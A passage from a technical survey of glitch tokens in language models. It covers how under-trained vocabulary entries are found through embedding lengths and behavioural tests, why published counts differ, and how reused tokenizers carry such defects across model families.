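| Separate embeddings, transformer | 152 | 47 (30.9%) |
| Separate embeddings, gated or hybrid | 38 | 20 (52.6%) |

Transformers, the standard design, use attention. Gated models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of the text, and hybrids combine the two. Liu and colleagues attribute short rows to weight decay acting on rows that get no gradient, which can happen in either design. They do not show that the gated design itself produces more short rows.

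The zero for tied models strongly supports using two different scores, and so does a small experiment. Liu and colleagues trained four tiny models, with tied or separate embeddings and with or without weight decay, and kept 500 tokens out of the training text. Only the model with both separate embeddings and weight decay had shrunken input rows for these tokens, and the shrinkage matched the decay formula to five significant digits. Its output rows kept their normal size. In released models, too, 92% of a sample of 979 near-zero tokens had output embeddings at least 0.3 times as long as the median. The length of the output row is therefore a poor sign of an unseen token, although its direction can still reveal one.

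The affected models include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The larger Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had no reachable tokens below the cut-off. They may still have under-trained tokens, because the cut-off is an absolute length and developers use different amounts of weight decay.

At a constant learning rate, the row in the earlier weight-decay example would need about 1.3 million steps to fall below the cut-off. A model trained for less time, or without decay on its embeddings, can contain many unseen tokens that the census does not detect.

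A test for near-zero rows can miss under-trained tokens. Liu and colleagues list no near-zero tokens for Phi-2, but Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in that model. Mistral 7B also passes the test, although punctuation followed by a carriage return is often under-trained in Mistral's models. In gpt-oss, about 936 rows form a separate group with lengths of around 2. These rows are almost certainly unused, since they include reserved tokens and bytes that can't occur in valid text, but they are about two million times longer than the cut-off.

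Land and Bartolo rank tokens within each model because the length of unused rows varies between models. Taking the lowest 2% works whether unused rows have a length of 2 or 3 × 10⁻¹², as long as trained rows are longer. The ranking is less reliable without weight decay, because the score can then separate unseen rows only if training has lengthened the others.

### Absent tokens and rare tokens

The length of an input embedding reveals tokens that never occurred in training much better than tokens that occurred a few times. Liu and colleagues checked this with OLMoE, an open model with published training text, by comparing its embeddings with token counts from a 364-million-token sample of that text. None of the 251 tokens with near-zero input embeddings occurred in the sample. Every token that did occur had an input embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60.

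The sample contains only about one in 14,000 of the 5.13 trillion training tokens, so a token could have occurred hundreds of times in training and still be missing from it. The row lengths are better evidence. Of the 251 rows, 250 were between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths long, about the length an untouched row would shrink to under the published learning rates and weight decay. With the Adam optimizer, even one occurrence changes a row by far more than that, so these 250 tokens almost certainly never occurred, or at least not after the early part of training. The other row was about 200,000 times longer, at 0.00000065, but still below the cut-off.

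A token that occurred a few times can therefore look much like a normal one by this measure. In gpt-oss, some of the Chinese spam phrases from o200k have unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would miss them. In OLMo, the method caught 175 of the 191 tokens that failed the repetition test, but that result doesn't show how many poorly learned tokens fail in other ways.

The near-zero tokens also make up a small part of the vocabulary, between 0.001% and 0.25% in the 20 affected gated and hybrid models, with a median of 0.04%. This is lower than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo report, as expected, because the near-zero criterion finds only tokens with no training at all.

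How often a user meets such tokens depends on the kind of text. Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 documents from each of several collections and found no near-zero tokens in English web pages, program code or mathematics. In Telugu text, which they used to continue training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 62 such tokens made up 32 of every million tokens, with at least one in 22.5% of batches of 16,384 tokens. Near-zero tokens in other models include Mongolian words in Cyrillic script and, in a base version of Kimi-Linear, the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. This marker would appear in every conversation if a developer trained the base model on chats without first repairing the token.

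### Patterns left by frequent strings

Researchers can also search the weights for strings that occurred unusually often in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the output embeddings, which breaks a table of numbers into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. Listing the tokens furthest along a direction can reveal a group of related strings without prompting the model.

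In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strong directions correspond to groups of ethically concerning words. The paper interprets these groups as a sign that the strings were over-represented in training, since a model could hardly form such a strong pattern from a few examples, and therefore distinguishes them from glitch tokens. It suggests that some of the other directions might overlap with glitch tokens, which would make the decomposition another way to find candidates, but it does not test this. In vocabularies with a lot of spam, a token's text alone does not show whether it is under-trained, because the model may have learned a suspicious-looking gambling phrase well.

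## Finding glitch tokens by testing a model's behaviour

Searching a model's weights finds tokens that the model hardly saw in training, but it cannot show whether the model mishandles them. It also misses tokens that fail for other reasons. The direct approach is to ask the model about every token and check its answers. A large vocabulary requires hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers have looked for ways to test only the tokens most likely to fail.

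### The repetition, spelling and length tests

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on three tasks that later work has adopted. The model must repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. For "Hello", the correct answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt shows solved examples with a word, a number and a string of symbols. It then supplies the opening words of the answer, which makes the model less likely to refuse or comment on the request.

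Li and colleagues ran the prompts at temperature 0, repeated each experiment five times, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. They tested seven models that use three different tokenizers, which have 182,517 entries between them, and found 7,895 glitch tokens (4.3%). Three of the researchers then sorted these by hand into five types.

| Type of string | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7b-chat |
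|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 8.0% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 26.1% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| No letters at all | }}"> | 36.4% | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | \GeneratedValue | 16.9% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Accented or non-Latin characters | réalis | 12.6% | 8.4% | 45.6% |

The types describe what a string looks like, not why it fails. "réalis" is a piece of ordinary French words, while " davidjl" comes from one user of a counting forum. The percentages mostly reflect what is in each vocabulary. GPT-4's cl100k contains many strings of code punctuation, and Llama 2's under-trained tokens are mainly long words from other languages.

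Li and colleagues also grouped the wrong answers into misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question and random characters. Random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task and 30% of Llama-2-7b-chat's. This difference again comes largely from the vocabulary, because the category covers only tokens without letters. Glitch tokens also led to longer answers, which averaged 199 tokens compared with 59 for normal tokens.

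### Searching for clusters of embeddings

When Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Llama-2-7b-chat in two dimensions, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. They built a search tool, GlitchHunter, on this pattern:

1. Link each token to the 50 tokens with the nearest embeddings, with stronger links for closer pairs.
2. Divide this network into groups using the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly linked clusters.
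3. Test about 5% of the tokens in each group.
4. Discard the groups in which no tested token fails.
5. Repeat with the remaining tokens until a round discards nothing, then report what is left.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first round tests about 1,600. If 4,000 tokens remain, the second round tests about 200 more.

On eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens (its precision), and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (its recall). Its listed times for the eight models average 83 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token, although the paper gives GlitchHunter's average as 73 minutes.

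As a baseline, Li and colleagues selected half the vocabulary at random and found only 39% of the glitch tokens. That is about the share expected if the program could draw the same token more than once. Without repeats, it should find about 50%, which is a fairer baseline for GlitchHunter's 63.2%. GlitchHunter still needed much less computation, since it processed about a quarter as much text as a full test.

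Li and colleagues reported that GlitchHunter had a recall of 65.0% on Llama-2-7b-chat, but Zhang and colleagues later measured 30.4%. GlitchHunter found more tokens in the later test, 1,955 instead of about 1,494. Its recall was lower because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the model, while the earlier figures imply about 2,300. Recall figures can be compared only if they use the same definition of a glitch token.

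### Classifying internal activations

GlitchProber, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, looks for signs of trouble in the model's layers. Its detector relies on their finding that attention weights and MLP activations differ between tokens the model can repeat and tokens it can't:

1. Choose 10% of the vocabulary at random, ask the model to repeat each token, and label it as glitch or normal.
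2. Record the attention weights and MLP activations for these tokens in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama-2-7b-chat).
3. Reduce each recording to 75 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the recordings vary most.
4. Train a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, on the labelled sample.
5. Run the model once on each of the other tokens and let the classifier flag the suspicious ones.
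6. Ask the model to repeat every flagged token, and clear those it repeats correctly.

The last step guarantees 100% precision, since it removes every token that passes the test. Recall averaged 64.5% over five models. Without the last step, the tool's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.86 to about 0.52. This implies that only about 40% of the tokens the classifier flagged were glitch tokens, so it works as a rough filter. Labelling 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary for training, instead of 10%, raised recall only from 69.2% to 78.1%.

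GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model on average, while the exhaustive search took almost 27 hours. The exhaustive search ran three tasks per token and generated about 20 tokens per answer. Most of the time saved comes from running the model only once per token in step 5. Land and Bartolo's test also needs only one run per prompt, so a developer could check the entire vocabulary with one of their prompts, using about as much compute as step 5 and no classifier that misses a third of the failures.

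### Searching for uncertain predictions

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searched for tokens that leave the model uncertain about what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a string and includes the start of the answer, up to the point where the token should appear. They then measure the uncertainty of the next prediction by its entropy:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. In the earlier example with "hat" at 70.5%, "cat" at 25.9%, "hats" at 3.5% and "at" at 0.02%, the entropy is 0.72. It would be close to 0 if the model gave "hat" nearly all the probability, and 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely.

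Calculating the entropy for every token would cost as much as testing them all. GlitchMiner instead calculates it for one token *t₀* and uses the gradient *g*, which shows how the entropy would change if the token's embedding moved slightly. It can then estimate the entropy of a nearby token *t* without running the model:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + g · (e_t − e_t₀)

For example, *t₀* has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), an entropy of 0.7 and a gradient of (−2, −1). A neighbour at (0.5, 0.6) differs by (−0.1, −0.2), so its estimated entropy is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Another neighbour at (0.7, 0.7) has an estimated entropy of 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the first is the better candidate.

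The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so GlitchMiner considers only the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the 8 with the highest estimates and continues from the one whose actual entropy is highest. It never tests a token twice. To count as a glitch, a token must fail this prompt and two others, one adapted from GlitchHunter and one from Land and Bartolo's magikarp.

Wu and colleagues compared how many glitch tokens each tool found among the first 2,000 it proposed.

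| Model | GlitchHunter | magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of ten models | 93 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average gain over magikarp is 10.7%, but it varies a lot. In the Qwen model, almost every token that either method proposed failed, so 2,000 proposals were too few to separate the methods. GlitchMiner had the largest advantage in Llama 2 and Mistral, which have small vocabularies. The base version of this Llama 2 model has so few confirmed under-trained tokens that magikarp's ranking soon runs out of them. Many of the extra tokens GlitchMiner finds in Llama 2 probably appeared often enough in training, but the model still fails to copy them.

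GlitchHunter's low scores are hard to reconcile with the 99.4% precision reported in the original paper. The stricter definition explains part of the gap. GlitchHunter also returns groups of tokens without ranking them, so its score depends on the order in which the testers list its output.

Entropy can also miss glitch tokens, because a model that confidently gives the same wrong word has low entropy. ChatGPT, for example, consistently replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute". Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in every model that Wu and colleagues examined, but an average can hide such cases. The conference version, *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026), published at AAAI in March 2026, also claims better accuracy and fewer queries than existing methods on ten models from five families.

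### Testing every entry, or only known ones

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which uses the same three tasks with more varied prompts. Its design was inspired by how people learn languages, and the paper claims that it detects glitch tokens better than earlier methods. In the GlitchPatch paper, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on every entry in ten vocabularies. A full test finds every token that meets its own definition of a glitch token, so its recall is 100%, but this doesn't show whether the definition is good. Full testing also takes a lot of compute, because each of the three answers per token can be up to 64 tokens long.

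Testing only strings that have caused trouble before takes much less compute. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, prompts a model to repeat strings from a fixed list that includes the GPT-2 vocabulary entries " SolidGoldMagikarp", " srfN" and " largeDownload". A model with a different vocabulary will usually split these into ordinary pieces, so passing the test is weak evidence that its own vocabulary has no glitch tokens.

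GlitchHunter, GlitchProber and GlitchMiner all need the model's weights or internal activations. Outsiders have to test closed models by sending prompts through the provider's interface, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used OpenAI's public tokenizers to list the vocabulary entries.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many glitch tokens a model has range from a few hundred to more than 20,000. The counts below are for Llama 3 8B (first row) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the others), both of which have 128,256 vocabulary entries.

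| Test | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% on all three repetition prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues: wrong on all three repetition prompts, among 2,000 tokens tested | 1,164 | 0.9% |
| Tang and colleagues: wrong on one repetition prompt | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues: wrong on repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.9% |
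| Tang and colleagues: wrong on repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The first two tests differ mainly in their pass mark. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and another token 30%, it will output the wrong token at temperature 0. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure, but Land and Bartolo count it as a pass. The count of 1,164 is also a minimum, since GlitchMiner stopped after 2,000 tokens.

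The increase to 11,733 is much larger, although the task is still repetition. Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary, including special tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo excluded. They also counted a token as a glitch token after one failure instead of three, and required the answer to match the token byte for byte. This rule probably fails some answers that drop a leading space, which models often do with normal tokens too.

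The wording of the prompt probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues used a single repetition prompt without examples and counted almost three times as many failures on Llama-2-7b-chat as Li and colleagues, whose prompts start with solved examples and also test spelling and length. Some of the extra failures may therefore have occurred because the prompt didn't make clear what to copy, and a few examples could prevent them.

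Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, of which 5,447 (24.7%) failed only the length task. Across the ten models, this share ranged from 15.0% in Llama 3.1 70B to 29.5% in Mistral 7B.

A model receives one vector for " hats" and has to learn from other text that the word has four letters, so it can fail this task even on a well-trained token. Li and colleagues recorded a similar failure in the spelling task, where GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y".

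Tang and colleagues defend the length task by pointing out that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes it. They conclude that most length failures are specific to the tokens and not just a general weakness in counting. This is reasonable, but a token can fail without being under-trained, because the characters in long strings, rows of identical symbols and runs of spaces are harder to count than those in short words.

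A comparison of the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which share a vocabulary, suggests that a model's general ability strongly affects how many tokens fail the length task. The 70B model had 56% fewer tokens that failed only that task (2,390 instead of 5,447), but only 14% fewer that failed repetition (10,049 instead of 11,733). The two models presumably learned from similar text, so if under-trained entries caused most of the length failures, the counts should have been closer.

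The frequency of the labelled tokens in ordinary text supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues counted how often each model's glitch tokens occurred in Alpaca-52k, a collection of instructions and answers for training chat models. Vicuna-13B's glitch tokens made up 6.7% of all tokens in the collection but only about 5% of the vocabulary, so the average "glitch token" was slightly more common than the average entry. That would be very unlikely if most of these tokens were strings that training had neglected.

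Tang and colleagues also replaced each labelled token with its separate characters or bytes. With the longest replacements allowed, Llama 3.1 8B still failed at least one task for 52% of its labelled tokens. Many of these failures persist without the original vocabulary entry, although the replacement may cause new errors because models rarely process words letter by letter.

The wider definition still has some support. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 labelled tokens for each of five models and gave the models more practical tasks: answering questions about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing names in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. How much of this is due to the tokens depends on how often the models fail the same tasks with normal tokens, but users would notice the errors either way.

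Failing the repetition test is the better evidence of a defective entry, because even a small model can easily copy a familiar string. Llama 3.1 8B makes a mistake in copying, spelling or counting 17% of the time. That rate is a poor estimate of how much of the vocabulary is under-trained, and Land and Bartolo's range of 0.1% to 1% is a better one.

### Failures with other causes

Testers can check whether a glitch token caused strange output by changing how the tokenizer splits the text without changing its meaning. In an example from Li and colleagues, text-davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio "Nitrome". When they removed the space before the name, the text contained the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. The question was otherwise identical, so the token very probably caused the error. The same check works for "fortawesome" and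 "fort awesome".

Some recorded glitches fail this kind of check. Li and colleagues count GPT-4 declining to repeat "retard" as a symptom of a glitch token. GPT-4 presumably recognised the word as a slur, which would mean it had learned the token well. Counting the refusal also conflicts with their definition, which excludes responses where the model raises a safety objection. Refusals and similar replies were only 1% of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task, so they have little effect on the totals.

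In a more prominent case, from July 2026, the prompt "see the below" drew strange text from Claude Opus 5. Tang and colleagues cite a LessWrong post titled *Opus 5 glitch text* as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. But "see", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, so the model must have seen them many times in training. The more likely cause is that the prompt refers to text the user never supplied, so the model had almost nothing to respond to and continued with whatever seemed plausible. One could test this by adding the missing text and by trying other unfinished prompts made of different words. If the strange output disappears when the text is added and returns with the other prompts, the vocabulary is not the cause.

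Tang and colleagues also cite a 2026 bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". Some glitch tokens cause endless repetition, but ordinary text can cause it too. Each repetition makes the same words more likely to come next, so a model can get stuck on a normal phrase. The word "token" in the title may just mean a unit of output.

A report that ChatGPT fails on a single word is not enough to blame the vocabulary. The word should be a single token in the model's tokenizer, which anyone can check for cl100k and o200k. The failure should also occur with several different prompts and disappear when a different spelling or an added space splits the word into other tokens. If the model still fails after the split, the cause is more likely a safety rule, a filter outside the model or a gap in the model's knowledge of the word. The two reports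 from 2026 show that current models can still produce strange output, but they are weak evidence of defective vocabulary entries in GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

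## How reused tokenizers carry defects from one model family to another

Several companies publish their tokenizers as free files, and other developers have used these files to train new language models from scratch instead of building their own vocabularies. Such a file contains the tokens and merge rules but not the text sample they were derived from. A developer who copies GPT-2's file gets the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" along with ordinary words, and nothing in the file shows that the name came from one counting forum.

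### Why developers reuse a vocabulary

Anyone who continues training an existing model has to keep its vocabulary, because each row of the embedding tables corresponds to a token number. If number 1917 stood for " world" and a new vocabulary gave that number to "cat", the model would look up the vector for " world" whenever the input contained "cat". Vicuna, a chat model made from Meta's Llama, therefore has the same 32,000 vocabulary entries as Llama.

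Developers can add entries to the end of a tokenizer's vocabulary without changing the existing ones. Rakuten extended Mistral's 32,000 entries to 48,000, mostly with Japanese strings, and then continued training. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in the resulting model. They include old defects such as " febbra" (the start of the Italian word for February), which also fails in Mistral 7B, and new ones among the Japanese fragments that Rakuten added.

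Many developers who train a model from scratch reuse an existing vocabulary, although they could build their own. Reuse saves them the work of collecting sample text and checking the resulting vocabulary, and existing software already supports the one they reuse. It also makes models easier to compare, because two models that split a text into the same tokens make the same number of predictions on it.

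Land and Bartolo found some of the highest numbers of under-trained tokens in models that reuse a large external tokenizer but are trained from scratch on different text.

### The main lines of descent

| Vocabulary | Entries | Models that use it or an extension of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Phi-2 |
| GPT-NeoX | about 50,280 | GPT-NeoX, Pythia, OLMo |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | Llama 2, Vicuna |
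| cl100k | about 100,000 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, StableLM2, Qwen, Llama 3 |
| o200k | about 200,000 | GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5, gpt-oss |

The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J with GPT-2's vocabulary and later built a new vocabulary of about the same size for GPT-NeoX. The group reused the new vocabulary for Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted it for OLMo.

Outside OpenAI, cl100k has had the widest influence. Stability AI changed it only slightly. Alibaba extended it to more than 150,000 entries for Qwen, and Meta added 28,000 entries for Llama 3. Llama 3.1 has the same 128,256 entries as Llama 3. Alibaba has since enlarged its vocabulary again, to 248,320 entries in the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models of 2026. The size doesn't show whether that vocabulary still contains the strings from cl100k.

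OpenAI itself reuses o200k. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tokenizer for these open-weight models adds tokens for a new chat format to the GPT-4o and o4-mini tokenizer, for a total of 201,088 entries.

Two models can also use the same tokenizer software with different vocabularies. Li and colleagues list Llama 2 and Mistral under one tokenizer, named after the program that loads both. The two models' vocabularies differ, although each has 32,000 entries.

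### One vocabulary, different training text

For each of three vocabularies, Land and Bartolo tested several models that use it. This provides a natural experiment in how different training text affects the same entries.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 | 999 |
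| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |
| cl100k | StableLM2 12B | 138 | 1,997 |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 70B | 462 | 2,540 |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 2,540 |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 2,047 | 2,968 |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 2,966 |

EleutherAI trained GPT-J on The Pile, the dataset from which it later built GPT-NeoX's vocabulary, so the table shows The Pile with two vocabularies of about the same size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 200 tokens failed in GPT-J. With the vocabulary built from The Pile, 10 failed in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia. When the Allen Institute used the same vocabulary with other text, 178 failed. The failures therefore come from the mismatch between the vocabulary and the dataset, not from either alone.

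Model size doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-J, Pythia and OLMo all have between 6 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, which is three times as large, did about as well as Pythia.

Weight decay may explain some of the gap between 14 and 178. Unlike GPT-NeoX and Pythia, OLMo 1.7 shrinks the rows of tokens that are missing from a batch, so between occurrences of a rare token it loses some of what it had learned about that token. Nobody has trained the two models with the same decay rule to find out how much of the gap this explains.

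The tokens that fail in OLMo suggest that the training text matters too. One of them, "medscimonit", looks like a short form of the journal title *Medical Science Monitor*. It probably came from the Pile, which contains a large collection of biomedical papers, and was rare in OLMo's training text. Many of the others are odd runs of punctuation.

Another failed token, "FFIRMED", appears among the examples for GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo. It is a fragment of "AFFIRMED", and all three models use the same tokenizer file, which has a merge rule that nearly always joins the fragment to the letter before it. "FFIRMED" therefore stays rare whatever text the developer trains on. By contrast, strings that depend on one source fail only if the new training text leaves out that source.

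GPT-2's vocabulary contains both kinds. The fragment " TheNitrome" is under-trained in both GPT-2 and Phi-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp", a complete username, fails in Phi-2 and GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

The models based on cl100k differ even more. Qwen1.5 32B had about 18 times as many failures as StableLM2. The published examples for StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen all include " ForCanBeConverted", so three companies inherited the same bad entry from OpenAI. This entry is another fragment, the beginning of " ForCanBeConvertedToF".

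Entries such as "$PostalCodesNL" are also sensitive to the surrounding text. The tokenizer produces this token only if the dollar sign comes directly before the name and nothing changes how the text splits there. Even a leading space gives different tokens. Land and Bartolo think this sensitivity, together with the unusual content, made such tokens more severely under-trained across models.

Not all the failures in Llama 3 and Qwen come from cl100k. Land and Bartolo found under-trained strings such as "krvldkf" and "ЎыџNЎыџN" among the 28,000 entries Meta added, and Alibaba's additions include archaic Chinese characters. The counts don't separate inherited entries from added ones. They also probably understate the total for Qwen1.5 32B, where 83% of the candidates failed, more than in the smallest Gemma.

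A model that reuses a tokenizer file inherits every token in it, but a token that caused trouble in an earlier model may not do so in the new one. A bug in a shared software library, by contrast, usually comes with the code. The developer's choice of training text can make an inherited token harmless or much worse.

### How far the failures of related models overlap

Two related models can have similar numbers of glitch tokens even if the tokens differ, so it would help to know which tokens fail in both. Li and colleagues published overlaps for the seven models they studied.

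| Models | Shared glitch tokens | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% |
| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 41.76% |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 1,070 | 33.56% |

The similarity isn't defined, but it is probably the number of shared glitch tokens divided by the number that are glitch tokens in at least one of the two models. By that definition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have 2,809 distinct glitch tokens between them. If both models had the same number, each would have 2,318, and 79% of each model's glitch tokens would also be glitch tokens in the other. The same calculation gives an overlap of 50% for the two Llama 2 models.

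Both overlaps are far above chance. Two random sets of 2,318 entries from a vocabulary of 100,260 would share about 54 tokens, and two sets of the size implied for Llama 2 would share about 140.

About half of the failures in one Llama 2 model do not occur in the other, even though Meta trained both on the same data with the same vocabulary. This is partly because the counts include spelling and length failures, which vary a lot between models. A stricter test would probably show more overlap. Land and Bartolo publish a full list of failed tokens for each model, so anyone could check this for Llama 3 8B and 70B.

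For current models, Tang and colleagues give only the number of failures.

| Vocabulary | Model | Fail repetition | Fail at least one of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 10,049 | 15,878 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 29,451 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 | 31,040 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 | 35,261 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 21,740 | 36,045 |
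| Gemma 4 | E4B | 23,464 | 48,287 |

Among models with the same vocabulary, the highest repetition count is 8% to 17% above the lowest. Under the wider definition, the gap is 20% to 39%. These gaps would fit a core of entries that fail in every model of the family, plus other failures that depend on how capable the model is. Some shared failures would be almost guaranteed, because the counts include control tokens and pieces of characters.

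The counts can't prove that the core exists, because Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-27B could fail on largely different tokens and still give these counts. No one has published the overlap for these pairs, so the extent to which 2026 models inherit each other's glitch tokens is still unmeasured.

### An old username in a new vocabulary

A bad entry can also get from one vocabulary to another without anyone copying a file. OpenAI did not make cl100k by extending GPT-2's vocabulary, yet " davidjl" is a single token in both. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both misread it, and Li and colleagues recorded GPT-3.5 repeating it as "justice".

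BPE creates entries only from the sample it receives, so even if the token dated back to GPT-2, as Willison presumed, it must have been frequent in the new sample too, unless OpenAI carried the string over by hand. The likely source is the same counting forum. The user davidjl123 ranked first there with 163,477 posts, so his name had the best chance of staying above the cut-off when the others fell below it. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the sample.

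Separately built vocabularies have many entries in common. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the tokenizer families of recent open models and found that most overlap substantially, often by more than 60%. It first removed the marks that tokenizers use for spaces and word pieces, so that " house" and "house" counted as one entry, which raises the figure. Most of the shared entries are presumably common words, which are no cause for concern. But if two vocabularies share an entry for one forum user's name, that suggests their tokenizers were trained on text from the same unusual source.

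Stability AI, Alibaba and Meta later reused cl100k's entries, so their vocabularies should also contain the name " davidjl", even if they collected no posts from the forum.

### Testing closed models with lists from open ones

Outside researchers cannot search a closed model's weights for under-trained tokens, but they can search an open model with the same vocabulary and test the tokens they find on the closed model.

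Land and Bartolo used open models that share OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary to find strings that OpenAI's own models mishandle. Their tests of the open models turned up " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly". Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled a Python list made up of such strings.

A tokenizer's vocabulary can help find glitch tokens even when there is no related open model. Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 2, so Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, which are likely to be unused fragments. They found "BFrontend", part of "DVBFrontend", and "TrileptonPatTuple", part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these strings caused errors in Claude 2.1. In one reply, the model wrote that the second and third strings in a list were identical to the first, so it evidently could not tell them apart.

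None of the strings caused failures in the Claude 3 models. According to a note in Anthropic's software, the published tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3, so the failures probably stopped because the vocabulary changed.

GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, o200k, and in 2024 no open model used it. Land and Bartolo therefore searched the vocabulary itself, as they had done for Claude 2. They found several phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements and a rare character that seemed to make GPT-4o end its text.

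### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, whose tokenizer is related to o200k. Lennart Finke, who wrote the post on gpt-oss's embedding lengths, used those lengths to choose test strings for GPT-5. Tang and colleagues cite his study as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5.

Finke sorted the gpt-oss vocabulary by the length of each token's embedding. Some of the longest embeddings belong to common English words such as " accordingly" and " code". Among tokens with characters outside basic English, the longest belong to Abkhaz words and Chinese advertising phrases. Weight decay should shrink the embeddings of rarely used tokens, and he had no firm explanation for why these are so long.

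According to its model card, gpt-oss has separate input and output embeddings, which answers one objection to Finke's interpretation of the shortest embedding rows as unused tokens. Each vector has 2,880 numbers, so one table for 201,088 tokens holds about 579 million. The card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output embeddings together, which is the size of two tables. The other objection, about the type of weight decay, is still open.

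Finke's first example was the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token in o200k. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat it, the model wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two words are close in meaning, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token even though it could not reproduce its letters.

For a larger test, he took the Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked five OpenAI models what language each was in and what it meant in English. He asked each model each question four times and counted "Japanese" as correct, since some of the strings could be either language. His published results have 49 rows.

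| Model | Right all four times | Right two or three times | Right once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

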